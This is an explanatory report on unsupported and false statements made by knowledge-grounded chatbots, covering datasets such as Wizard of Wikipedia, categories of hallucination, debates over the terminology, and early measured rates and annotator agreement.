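# Non-factual statements in knowledge-grounded chatbot responses

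## What is a knowledge-grounded chatbot, and when is its reply non-factual?

A knowledge-grounded chatbot is a conversational system that receives a text along with the conversation and should base its reply on that text. The text may be a sentence from an encyclopedia, a company's refund policy, or a few web pages that a search engine has just returned. Developers supply the text because it can be current and anyone can check the reply against it. A language model on its own has only what it learned in training, which goes out of date and is stored in parameters that people can't read as they would a page.

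Chatbots of this kind still make statements that the text does not support, and statements that are untrue. Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating these two failures as one. They are separate because a reply can be true without support from the text, or can repeat an error in the text.

### How a reply comes about

*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system of this type, and its steps are a fair guide to the general design. The system uses the topic and the last two turns of the conversation as three separate queries to search 5.4 million Wikipedia articles. This automatic search, called retrieval, matches words and short phrases and returns seven articles for each query. The system splits the first paragraph of each article into sentences, and a neural network scores every sentence against the conversation. The sentence with the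 highest score becomes the source, the text on which the reply should rest. On topics seen in training, the best selection model picked the same sentence as a human speaker only about a quarter of the time. Several sentences may serve equally well, so this figure may overstate the failure rate, but the choice of source is still a guess made before the system starts writing.

Then the pretrained generator takes over. This is a language model that developers first train on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and then adapt to write replies. Call the conversation x, the source k and the reply y, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The generator gives the reply a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

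p(y | x, k) = p(y₁ | x, k) × p(y₂ | x, k, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, k, y₁, y₂) × …

At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule then determines the next token, either by searching for a sequence with a high total probability or by drawing at random from the more likely tokens. That token joins the input for the next step, so if a wrong name appears early in the sentence, every later token depends partly on it.

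The source enters this formula only as a condition, making some tokens more likely but ruling none out. Training does not change that. In *Rome was built in 1776*, Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) adapted the language model GPT-2 in the usual way. They fed it a conversation and a knowledge sentence, then adjusted its parameters to make the human-written reply more probable. This objective does not favour a true claim over a false one that a person might equally have written. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion essay by three philosophers, says of chatbots in general that "nothing about the process checks whether the text is true."

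Developers can add a check after the chatbot generates replies. In *RHO (ρ)*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022) had their system write several candidate replies, and a second model picked the one it could best trace back through a graph of known facts. This still checks replies against the source, so if the graph contains an error, the second model will favor a reply that repeats it.

### Wizard of Wikipedia

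Wizard of Wikipedia is also the name of the dataset that Dinan and colleagues released with their system, and researchers trained and tested most of the early knowledge-grounded chatbots on it. It holds 22,311 conversations with 201,999 turns, on 1,365 topics that include commuting, Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Crowdworkers wrote the conversations in pairs. One played the apprentice, a curious learner, and the other played the wizard, who could see Wikipedia passages that the apprentice could not. Before each reply, the wizard chose the most relevant of about 61 candidate sentences and wrote the reply with that sentence in view. Wizards could also declare that they were using no sentence, and did so 6.2% of the time. Almost every wizard turn therefore comes with a source that a person chose for it, which makes the dataset convenient for studying whether replies stay with their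 sources.

However, Dinan and colleagues told the wizards not to parrot the passages and to present what they found in a fun and engaging way. In one conversation, the wizard faithfully relays a sentence about lifeguards who carry out mountain rescues. A little later, the wizard mentions having spent time around beaches and not being a strong swimmer, details that could not have come from an encyclopedia. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021) observes that people naturally embellish in this way even when discussing a document.

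In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked two linguists to compare 200 wizard replies with their sources. The linguists found that 62% of the replies contained something the source did not support, with 19.7% going beyond the source entirely and 42.3% in part. Non-expert annotators reviewed 4,000 replies and found unsupported content in 74.4%.

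Neither figure is an error rate, because Dziri and colleagues counted a reply as hallucinated if the source could not verify it, "even if it is true in the real world". They also counted opinions and feelings, and such personal statements made up about half of the hallucinations they found. The wizards were mostly being sociable, but a generator that learns to imitate them learns to make statements its source does not support, and it has no personal experiences to draw on.

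### Three questions about a reply

We can ask three questions about a chatbot's reply: does it contain anything to verify, does the source support it, and is it true? The answers can differ, as a tennis example from Santhanam and colleagues shows clearly. One speaker has praised Andy Murray and asked who the other likes best. The chatbot's source is a sentence explaining that the "Big Four" of men's tennis are Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal, Novak Djokovic and Andy Murray.

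A reply is non-verifiable if it makes no factual claim that can be checked. "I like Federer and Nadal. I think Federer is the best" is non-verifiable, even though both names come from the source. Questions, suggestions and small talk are also non-verifiable. Such replies made up about a third of the relevant replies that Santhanam and colleagues collected from their models. "Rafael Nadal is my favorite of the Big Four" also expresses an opinion, but it includes the claim that Nadal is one of the Big Four, which the source confirms.

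One reply expresses a liking for Djokovic and adds, "He has played in the top ten singles players of the world." The source doesn't mention rankings, so the claim is unsupported, but it is true, since Djokovic has been ranked first in the world. Santhanam and colleagues, whose annotators compared replies only with the source, say just that the claim "may still be correct".

Their annotators first rated how relevant a reply was and how much it needed verifying, without seeing the source. They were then shown the source and judged whether the reply was accurate with regard to it, and whether the reply made up information beyond what the conversation and the source provided. The Djokovic reply got a yes on both questions. It counts as consistent, presumably because it contradicts nothing, and as hallucinated because it adds something. Yet the caption to the same example describes it as not consistent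 with the knowledge. "Consistent" can mean that the source contains nothing against a claim or that it contains something for it, and a supported claim has to meet the second, stricter test.

It is sensible to set aside replies with nothing to verify, but this category can include false statements. Santhanam and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is asked whether it has cold winters and answers yes, because it lives in the Arctic region. The reply needs no checking if it is treated as personal chat, even though it is plainly false as a statement from a computer program.

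Santhanam and colleagues assumed that the source was correct and left truth about the world to later work. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what happens when that assumption fails, using an imagined document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. Asked where the Games took place according to the document, the chatbot answers Paris, which is true but not supported by the document. If it answered Mars, it would report the document correctly but make a false statement about the Games. The more familiar case is a reply that is both unsupported and false. In an example from *RHO*, a reply names Patrick Stewart as the director of *X-Men 2*, while the source names Bryan Singer.

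| | True of the world | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | Nadal is one of the Big Four. | The 2024 Olympics took place on Mars (the source contains the error). |
| **The source does not support it** | Djokovic has been in the world's top ten. | Patrick Stewart directed *X-Men 2*. |

You can tell which row of this table a reply belongs in by comparing it with its source, but finding the right column takes evidence from elsewhere. How much this matters depends on the use. If a customer asks a shop's chatbot about the shop's own refund rules, the written policy more or less is the fact, so the two distinctions nearly coincide. If someone asks about a medicine and the chatbot works from whatever web page the search returned, the two can differ greatly, because the page itself may be wrong.

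### Contradicting the source and adding to it

Unsupported claims fall into two types, whose usual names come from research on automatic summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). They called an error intrinsic when the summary misrepresented material from the article, and extrinsic when it added material that was not in the article. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for London mayor and would probably face Sadiq Khan. A summary that called Khan a "former London mayor" had an intrinsic error, and one that gave Goldsmith the first name Nigel had an extrinsic error.

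*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) sharpened this into the definitions that most later work cites. An intrinsic error contradicts the source, while an extrinsic error is a claim that the source can neither support nor contradict. The survey reuses the tennis conversation to illustrate both. "I like Roger Nadal the most!" is intrinsic because it garbles two of the four names, and the remark about Djokovic's ranking is extrinsic. A single reply can contain both kinds of error. The reply that names the wrong director for *X-Men 2* also gives a date, 2004, that the source cannot confirm. It is therefore better to judge each claim separately than to give the whole reply one label.

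An intrinsic error is false if the source is right, but an extrinsic addition may be true, and calling it an "error" presumes that the chatbot should not have added anything. Maynez and colleagues argued that such additions are acceptable if they are factual and improve the summary. For example, one of their summaries correctly dated the London election to 2016, though the article never mentions the year. The case for tolerating additions is stronger in conversation because, as Ji and colleagues point out in their survey, people want a partner who is engaging as well as faithful.

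Maynez and colleagues found, though, that more than 90% of the extrinsic material in the summaries was erroneous. This figure is a poor guide to current chatbots, because the systems dated from 2020 or earlier, and those that started from pretrained models already had the largest share of true additions. But it does explain why so many researchers came to treat "unsupported" as a proxy for "false".

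Later papers changed the meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". In *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022) studied chatbots that skip retrieval and rely on knowledge stored in their parameters during pretraining. Because these chatbots have no source to contradict, they used "intrinsic" for untrue statements, such as a wrong birthday for a celebrity, and "extrinsic" for irrelevant ones, such as a history of football in answer to a question about the number of teams in the NFL. Bang and colleagues later called a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the input or isn't supported by it, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows Bang and colleagues in separating hallucination from factuality.

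Bang and colleagues define hallucination by consistency rather than truth. Judging truth requires an outside authority, which can be hard to find and open to dispute, whereas consistency can be judged by comparing the output with the information the model had. For example, a model whose training ended in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer has been false since the Paris Games, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it matches the training data. Their definition is hard to apply in practice because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. They work around this by assuming that the data includes Wikipedia and by asking about things that do not exist.

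The remark about Djokovic's ranking is thus extrinsic under the survey's definition, but Sun and colleagues would not count it as an error because it is true and relevant. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, it is arguably intrinsic. Two published rates of "extrinsic hallucination" may therefore measure almost entirely different things. The text below uses the survey's definitions, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one adds to it.

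### The dispute over "hallucination"

The word "hallucination" is older than chatbots. In computer vision, it first referred to the useful practice of filling in plausible detail in a blurred image. Ji and colleagues defend its use for text by analogy with psychology, where a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real. Similarly, invented text seems to have a factual basis.

Critics of the word "hallucination" reply that a chatbot perceives nothing. The Scientific American essay contrasts chatbots with Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there because his eyesight, which normally connects him to the world, has failed. No such faculty fails when a chatbot produces a falsehood, because the same process produces its true statements. The essay proposes "bullshit" instead, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. It adds that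 psychological language can shift blame away from the people who build and use these programs. The argument about process is good, but it makes "bullshit" useless for measurement. If a chatbot is "bullshitting even when it says true things", as the essay claims, the term cannot pick out the false ones.

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for a false account that fills a gap in memory without any intent to deceive. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* agrees that the behaviour is similar but argues that the mechanism is different, since a language model has no memory of past events to have gaps in. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for a claim that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random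 seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant on one run and the wrong one on the next. A popular misconception that the model repeats every time is not a confabulation in this sense.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three words, even as metaphors, because they think the human mind is the wrong comparison. A 2026 proposal would instead keep "hallucination", but only for confident errors, meaning false claims made with no sign of doubt.

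In the rest of this report, a false claim is one that is untrue of the world, whatever the source contains, and an unsupported claim is one that the source does not back, whether or not it is true. The word "hallucination" appears only where a study uses it for its own measure, along with that study's definition.

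## What kinds of false claims do chatbots make?

A chatbot's false claim may get a date wrong or describe a book that doesn't exist, and readers need different evidence to catch each error. The remedies also differ, so *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that tests models in small artificial worlds, argues against calling both misread facts and trusted misinformation "hallucination". The working classification here has nine kinds, which overlap because some describe what is wrong with the words and others describe where the error came from. For example, a reply that names a footballer's old club as the current one contains both a wrong name and an outdated fact.

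### Mistakes about real things

The simplest kind of false claim is a wrong name, date or number in an otherwise sound sentence. *FineDialFact* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reply dates the 1963 NFL draft to November 28, 1962, while the Wikipedia passage used as evidence gives December 3. Nothing in the sentence looks odd, because the date is only five days off. A reader needs to know the right date to spot the error, and can find it on one reliable page.

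It is less clear how far off a number must be before a claim is false. Another reply in the same collection gives the capacity of the Stade de France as 80,000. The figure in the evidence is 80,698, and the annotators marked the claim as refuted, though many people would call it rounding. When Chen and colleagues tested the language model Qwen3-32B on this claim, the model rejected it under one prompt and accepted it as a reasonable approximation under another.

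A chatbot can also state a false connection between real things. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, had students mark the errors in chatbot replies. One reply credits Sebastian Barry's novel *A Long Long Way* with the 2005 Dublin Literary Award. Both are real, but the novel did not win the award. A search for either name turns up plenty of pages, which is falsely reassuring. The reader has to check the connection itself, in this case by looking at the list of winners.

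Similarly, a chatbot may cite a real source for something it does not contain. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions for testing language models, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper exists and the citation details are correct, but the questions were required to have answers that would not change over time. Fan and colleagues therefore check separately whether each cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. In their tests, citations failed the second check far more often.

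To notice this kind of error, a reader must open the source and often read well past the abstract, since the relevant detail may be in a footnote. Two postgraduate annotators spent around ten hours on about 120 claims from only ten replies.

### Inventions

Some false claims are about people, works or places that do not exist. In one reply that Mishra and colleagues collected, a chatbot lists secondary home grounds of Afghanistan's cricket team, including the Mis Ainak Cricket Ground in Logar and the Bost University Cricket Ground in Helmand. The annotators marked both as invented. They marked the first entry, the Kandahar Cricket Stadium, as contradicted by the evidence but not invented.

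An invention is harder to expose than a wrong date because the reader has to show that something does not exist. One failed search is weak evidence that a provincial cricket ground is made up. According to Mishra and colleagues, one reference is usually enough to identify a wrong name, but a fabricated name requires thorough checking across several sources. Invented publications are easier to detect, since a real paper should appear in a catalogue under its title. Invented software may be exposed when the user tries to install it. For example, if a chatbot recommends pandas-pro, a made-up package described by Fan and colleagues, the installation command fails.

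### A true policy with a false detail

Often a chatbot's reply is mostly true but includes one false detail. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded damages over one such detail. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died. The chatbot correctly replied that the airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family, but wrongly added that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy excluded requests made after travel.

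Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto and another back, applied for the reduction on November 17, and did not get it. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that its reply linked to a page with the correct rule. The airline also argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal rejected this argument, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. By the decision's own figures, the damages should have been $670.88, because two of its sums are each off by ten dollars.

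The false rule included a deadline and a named form, as a real rule would. To catch the error, a customer had to open the linked page and compare the two texts clause by clause. The Civil Resolution Tribunal did not expect customers to do this, because it saw no reason why Moffatt should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the evidence does not establish that the case involved hallucination by a language model, though people often cite it as an example. A language model may have generated the rule, or an employee may have typed it into a script.

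### Errors with an outside origin

Some false claims begin with the user, who builds a falsehood into the question or presses the model until it agrees. The data scientist Teresa Kubacka made up a physical phenomenon, the "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", and asked ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT gave a plausible explanation with citations, and Kubacka checked whether she had accidentally typed the name of something real. She knew she had invented the term, but a reader who believes a false premise has no reason to doubt the answer, and so needs to check the question first.

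More recent models seem to handle complete fabrications better. Fan and colleagues asked several of them about fictitious artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was fictitious, and struggled more with the obscure ones. The researchers guess that the training data contains just enough about an obscure item for a model to produce an answer, but that the answer is likely to be wrong.

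Chatbots also repeat common misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans built the test TruthfulQA (2022) from questions that people often answer wrongly. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, the language model GPT-3 answered that it can help. To check such a claim, the reader needs a source that addresses the belief directly, such as medical guidance, because popular web pages may repeat the mistake. Asking the chatbot again doesn't help if it has learned to repeat the misconception every time.

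A chatbot may also make a claim that used to be true. Mishra and colleagues illustrate their method with a correction that replaces Barcelona with Miami in a text about the footballer Lionel Messi, who left Barcelona in 2021. Older pages will still give the outdated version, so a reader has to suspect that the fact can change and find a recent page. Mishra and colleagues group this error with wrong names, while Fan and colleagues exclude errors due to stale training data from their definition of hallucination, because they think these reflect a different weakness.

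### One reply, claim by claim

A reply can mix several of these kinds of false claims with true statements, so most recent studies split it into claims before judging it. For example, Chen and colleagues split a sentence about a gas power plant into three claims: the plant is in the village of Misterskaya, Misterskaya is in the Republic of Bashkortostan, and Bashkortostan is in Russia. The third claim is true regardless of where the plant is.

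The reply about *A Long Long Way* is a fuller example. Its four sentences split into ten claims. The right-hand column gives the annotators' verdicts from Mishra and colleagues. "No error marked" means the annotators found nothing wrong, which is weaker than confirming the claim.

| Sentence | Claim | Annotators' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sebastian Barry wrote the novel. | No error marked |
| 2 | It first appeared in 2005. | No error marked |
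| 2 | Faber and Faber published it. | Wrong name; should be Viking Press |
| 2 | The publisher is British. | Wrong; should be American |
| 3 | Its hero is Willie Dunne, an Irish soldier. | No error marked |
| 3 | Dunne's loyalties are divided during the First World War. | No error marked |
| 4 | Critics praised the novel. | No error marked |
| 4 | It received several literary awards. | No error marked |
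| 4 | One of them was the 2005 Dublin Literary Award. | Contradicted by the evidence |
| 4 | It was on the Man Booker shortlist that year. | No error marked |

In the last sentence, the false award appears between a general statement about awards and a statement about a famous prize, neither of which drew an objection. A reader who remembers the Booker shortlist may well trust the rest of the sentence as a result.

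The verdicts on the second sentence are doubtful. Faber and Faber is Barry's London publisher and released the novel there in 2005, so the reply seems to be right about the British edition and the correction right about the American one. The annotators had about ten minutes for each passage and presumably checked a page that named only Viking. The two claims also depend on each other, because no one can judge "The publisher is British" without first settling whether it refers to Faber and Faber, which is British, or Viking, which is not.

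### Four published schemes

In *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, Das, Saha and Srihari (2023) examined only wrong entities, such as incorrect names of people, films or companies. Their chatbot, a version of GPT-2, drew on a knowledge graph, which stores facts as relations between pairs of entities, such as "directed by" between a film and a person. They kept the split between extrinsic and intrinsic errors, with the graph as the source, and subdivided each type mainly by how close the wrong entity was to the right one.

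If the right answer is Christopher Nolan, Steven Spielberg is a "soft" extrinsic error because the two are alike, Joe Biden is a "hard" one, and Warner Bros., an entity of a different but related type, is a "grouped" one. *The Dark Knight Rises*, which the knowledge graph connects to Nolan, is a soft intrinsic error. The rest of the eight modes cover unrelated entities from the graph, entities repeated from earlier in the conversation, and errors that follow from an earlier error.

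Das and colleagues generated 200 replies with each of four decoding settings and paid crowdworkers to label them. Between 21% and 37% of the replies contained an error, depending on the setting. The Spielberg kind of error, which is a plausible one, was the most common under all four settings, at 9% to 16% of replies. It was also the hardest for software to detect. On artificially altered conversations, the best detectors had an F1 score of 74.8 out of 100 for this kind and at least 87 for each of the others. F1 combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of errors it finds. All of these labels record whether the graph supports a claim, not whether the claim is true.

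Mishra and colleagues use a broader set of six categories. Three cover contradictions of the evidence: a wrong entity, a wrong relation, and a sentence that is wrong as a whole. The other three are invented things, subjective statements, and factual statements that no evidence on the web can settle. Because opinions count as errors, a reply that calls JetBlue the most luxurious airline in the continental United States contains one. This standard makes sense for an encyclopedia entry but would be harsh for a sociable chatbot.

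The sample was 600 replies, 200 each from ChatGPT and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. Wrong entities made up 48.3% of the errors, contradicted sentences 18.1% and inventions 14.1%. However, an appendix to the same paper puts wrong entities at 28.4% and unverifiable statements at 40.3%, which is hard to reconcile with the main figures. The only consistent finding is that wrong relations are rare, at 2% to 5%. The categories are also difficult to apply, since pairs of annotators agreed on the exact type of error only 60.3% of the time. The chatbots answered without a source, so the mix of errors may differ for knowledge-grounded systems.

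Chen and colleagues label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, with Wikipedia and the conversation as evidence, but do not classify errors. Of 1,000 claims, 381 were supported, 97 refuted and 522 undecided. These are not error rates for chatbots, because the collection mixes model replies with human ones. The large undecided group combines opinions, true claims missing from the retrieved passages, and inventions not covered by Wikipedia. *VISTA*, a newer scheme for conversations, divides such a group into subjective statements, contradicted statements, statements that lack evidence, and refusals to answer.

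The narrowest scheme is also the most exactly defined. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M3*, write a claim as

p = ⟨r; e₁, …, eₖ; a⟩

where r is a relation, e₁ to eₖ are the named entities it connects, and a stands for attributes such as dates and quantities. They compare each claim with a reference text that they take to be correct. An entity error has the same r and a as a claim in the reference but differs in at least one entity. In a relation error the entities match, but r or a differs. A sentence error corresponds to nothing in the reference. Under these definitions a wrong date is a relation error, whereas Mishra and colleagues use a wrong birth date for Messi as their standard example of an entity error.

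The shares of each kind of error in *Halluverse-M3* don't show how common each kind is in real chatbots' answers, because the researchers had a language model insert one error of a randomly chosen kind into each correct text. They then measured how well models could name the kind of error when shown the original and altered texts side by side. In English answers, the best model, GPT-4o, correctly identified 96.1% of entity errors, 86.7% of relation errors and 74.4% of sentence errors, though it had an advantage because it had also inserted them. Accuracy followed the same order for every model in all four languages tested, which suggests that a free-standing false sentence is harder to classify than a wrong name.

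Applied to the same claims, the four sets of definitions give roughly these labels:

| Claim | Das and colleagues | Mishra and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Abdaljalil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg directed a film that Nolan directed. | Soft extrinsic | Entity | Refuted | Entity |
| The 1963 draft took place on November 28. | Extrinsic or intrinsic, depending on the graph | Entity | Refuted | Relation |
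| Afghanistan has a cricket ground at Mis Ainak. | Extrinsic | Invented | Probably undecided | Entity or sentence, depending on the reference |
| Messi is the best player in the world. | Not covered | Subjective | Undecided | Sentence, if the reference lacks it |

None of the four schemes has a separate category for a misused source, an accepted premise, a popular misconception or an outdated fact. An annotator who compares a sentence with the evidence can see that a name is wrong, but not whether the model took it from an old web page or from the user's question. This limits how well the published shares of each error type can explain why errors occur. Knowing an error's form helps a reader or a detector find it, but a developer needs to know its origin to prevent it. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues) likewise argues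 that existing ways of representing hallucinations restrict which errors researchers can record.

### False claims about the chatbot itself

The ninth kind is a false statement that a chatbot makes about itself. Santhanam and colleagues, for example, report a chatbot's claim to live in the Arctic region. A reader who knows that a program wrote this can tell it is false without consulting a document. Other statements are harder to check. If a chatbot claims to have read a customer's file before answering, the customer would need a record of what the program did to verify the claim, and few services show one.

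The schemes classify such statements in incompatible ways. Chen and colleagues tell annotators to label private information non-verifiable, so it counts as undecided. Mishra and colleagues would probably count it as an error, since their unverifiable category includes private details. Santhanam and colleagues classify the Arctic reply as "personal information", one of their non-verifiable types.

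Annotators in the study compared only verifiable replies with the source, so replies labelled unverifiable were left out of the count. Most of the excluded replies were presumably harmless chat, but nobody checked them for truth. The study's rates of inconsistency and hallucination therefore omit any false claims that annotators mistook for small talk.

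## How often did the first knowledge-grounded chatbots go beyond their sources?

Researchers began to count unsupported claims in chatbot replies around 2021, when a typical knowledge-grounded chatbot was a language model such as GPT-2, adapted to the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. Those systems are obsolete, and their error rates are not reliable estimates for current ones, but the early studies are still worth reading closely because their results differ so widely. For GPT-2 models supplied with a suitable source, one team reported hallucination in as few as 3% of replies and another in 81%. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in what each team counted as hallucination.

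### GPT-2 in 36 versions

Santhanam and colleagues took 100 five-turn conversations from the Wizard of Wikipedia test set and had 36 versions of GPT-2 write the next reply to each, for a total of 3,600 replies. The versions combined four model sizes, three ways of supplying the source and three decoding methods.

In the easiest condition, the source was the sentence that the human wizard had chosen for that turn. In the next condition, a program represented every sentence in about 5 million Wikipedia articles as a vector, a list of numbers that roughly encodes its meaning. It then averaged the vectors of the turns in the conversation and supplied the sentence whose vector was closest to that average. In the hardest condition, a retrieval model called Dense Passage Retriever searched 21 million Wikipedia passages, using only the last turn as its query, and supplied the top result. The two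 retrieval conditions are closer to real use because no person picks the source.

The decoding methods differed in how much randomness they used. Beam search keeps the five most likely partial replies at each step. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Delayed beam search draws each of the first five tokens at random from the ten most likely, then switches to beam search.

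Crowdworkers judged the replies in the two stages described earlier. The researchers dropped replies that scored below 3 out of 5 in the first stage. This left 2,781 appropriate replies, of which 1,869 contained claims worth checking. In the second stage, three crowdworkers rated the consistency of each remaining reply as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a reply counted as hallucinated if most of them said it contained made-up information.

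The hallucination rate ranged from 3.2%, for the largest model given the wizard's sentence, to 43.2%, for the smallest model given a passage retrieved from the 21 million passages. Both used nucleus sampling. The average rate for each of the three decoding methods was between 22% and 24%, so the table below averages over them.

| Source | Small | Medium | Large | XL | All sizes | Replies judged, of 1,200 |
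|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard's own sentence | 19.5% | 14.6% | 13.1% | 6.4% | 13.4% | 780 |
| Nearest sentence | 26.4% | 19.2% | 24.6% | 24.2% | 23.6% | 607 |
| Retrieved passage | 37.6% | 30.9% | 26.5% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 483 |

(The published counts for the 36 versions add up to 1,870, one more than the stated total.)

The rate more than doubles from the top row to the bottom row. Average consistency also drops, from 0.83 with the wizard's sentence to 0.73 with the nearest sentence and 0.65 with the retrieved passage. An example in the paper's appendix suggests one possible reason. Someone asks what year Dylan's Candy Bar, a chain of sweet shops, was founded. The source gives only the owner's name, but the model replies that the chain was founded in the late 1800s, more than a century too early. The model can produce an answer even when the source lacks one, and weaker retrieval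 presumably makes such gaps more common.

The three conditions differ in more than retrieval quality, though. In the last one, the models received a passage instead of the single sentences they were trained on, and the search used less of the conversation. The right-hand column also shows that fewer replies passed the first stage when the source was poor. The hallucination rate excludes replies that went off topic because of an irrelevant passage.

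### How far the figures can be trusted

The crowdworkers judged 52 replies per version on average, and as few as 33 for one of them. For a rate p measured on n replies, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.18 and n = 52, the margin of error is about 0.10, so a measured rate of 18% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 8% to 28%. The lowest rate in the study comes from about two hallucinated replies out of 61, and the highest from 16 out of 37. Those two versions surely differ, but most of the versions in between can't be ranked. For instance, Santhanam and colleagues say that delayed beam search does well for larger models with retrieved passages, but their best result there, 18.2%, is six hallucinated replies out of 33.

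The effect of the source is more certain. Each row of the table pools at least 483 replies, which reduces the margin of error to two to four percentage points, or somewhat more because the same 100 conversations are used throughout.

The effect of model size is less clear. Santhanam and colleagues conclude that larger models hallucinate less, and with the wizard's sentence the average rate falls steadily as model size increases, from 19.5% to 6.4%. With the nearest sentence, however, the medium model has the lowest average, and the largest does hardly better than the smallest. With retrieved passages, the improvement stops at the second-largest model. Larger models may use a good source better without handling a bad one much better, but these samples are too small to tell.

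True additions, such as the remark about Djokovic's ranking, also count as hallucinations, and a larger sample would not fix this. Worse retrieval probably produces more true additions, because a model given an irrelevant passage may still answer correctly from what it learned in pretraining. The rise from 13% to 30% therefore does not show an equal rise in false claims.

### Agreement between annotators

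The crowdworkers often disagreed with one another. Santhanam and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for agreement by luck:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement between annotators, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected from randomly shuffled labels. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The crowdworkers' alpha was 0.15 for consistency and 0.21 for hallucination.

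The correction for chance agreement matters because most replies were not hallucinated. If 20% of the labels are "yes", two labels drawn at random will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. An alpha of 0.21 then means that two annotators differed on about 25% of replies. They agreed on the other 75%, which is only 7 points more than the 68% expected from random labels.

For a second set, Santhanam and colleagues used three internal annotators instead of the public crowd. They judged replies that the smallest model generated from the wizard's sentence with nucleus sampling. Of 1,000 replies, 584 passed the first stage. Alpha rose to 0.80 for consistency and 0.86 for hallucination. Assuming again that 20% of labels are "yes", an alpha of 0.86 corresponds to disagreement on fewer than 5% of replies.

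People can apply these labels reliably, at least when they have training and a single relevant sentence to read. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) supports this with an agreement score (alpha) of 0.79 among nine full-time annotators who judged whether Wizard of Wikipedia replies were fully supported. But the second set, which the researchers built mainly to test an automatic detector, contains no retrieved sources, so it cannot confirm the rise in hallucination from one source condition to the next. That finding still rests on the crowd's labels.

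The effect of low agreement on the rates depends on the kind of mistake annotators make. Random mistakes raise low rates of unsupported replies, because there are more supported replies to mislabel than unsupported ones. They also shrink real differences between conditions, so the true effect of the source could be larger than the measured one. A systematic bias would be harder to detect. When Rashkin and colleagues compared their annotators with two experts on other material, the experts tended to be stricter with the models.

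The crowd annotators may also have been lenient in Santhanam's two sets. The internal annotators rated 82 of their 584 replies (14%) below the midpoint for consistency. The crowd rated 251 of 1,869 (13%) below it, although more than half of the crowd's replies were based on retrieved sources, which should have produced more failures. The comparison is loose because the crowd's set came only from the smallest model.

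### The habit in the training data

The linguists who worked with Dziri and colleagues found unsupported material in 62% of the wizards' replies. They also examined 200 replies from each of two other datasets that developers used to train knowledge-grounded chatbots. In CMU-DoG, where people discuss films and can draw on a section of a Wikipedia article, 66.5% of the replies contained unsupported material. The figure was 63.9% in TopicalChat, where people discuss many subjects and can draw on facts from Wikipedia, Reddit and news articles.

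These totals are close, but only 19.7% of replies in Wizard of Wikipedia had no supported content, compared with 46.8% in TopicalChat and 61.4% in CMU-DoG. The length of the sources may explain part of the difference. Writers in Wizard of Wikipedia had about 27 words of source text, while those in the other two datasets had some 200 to 300, which is a lot to read between turns of a chat.

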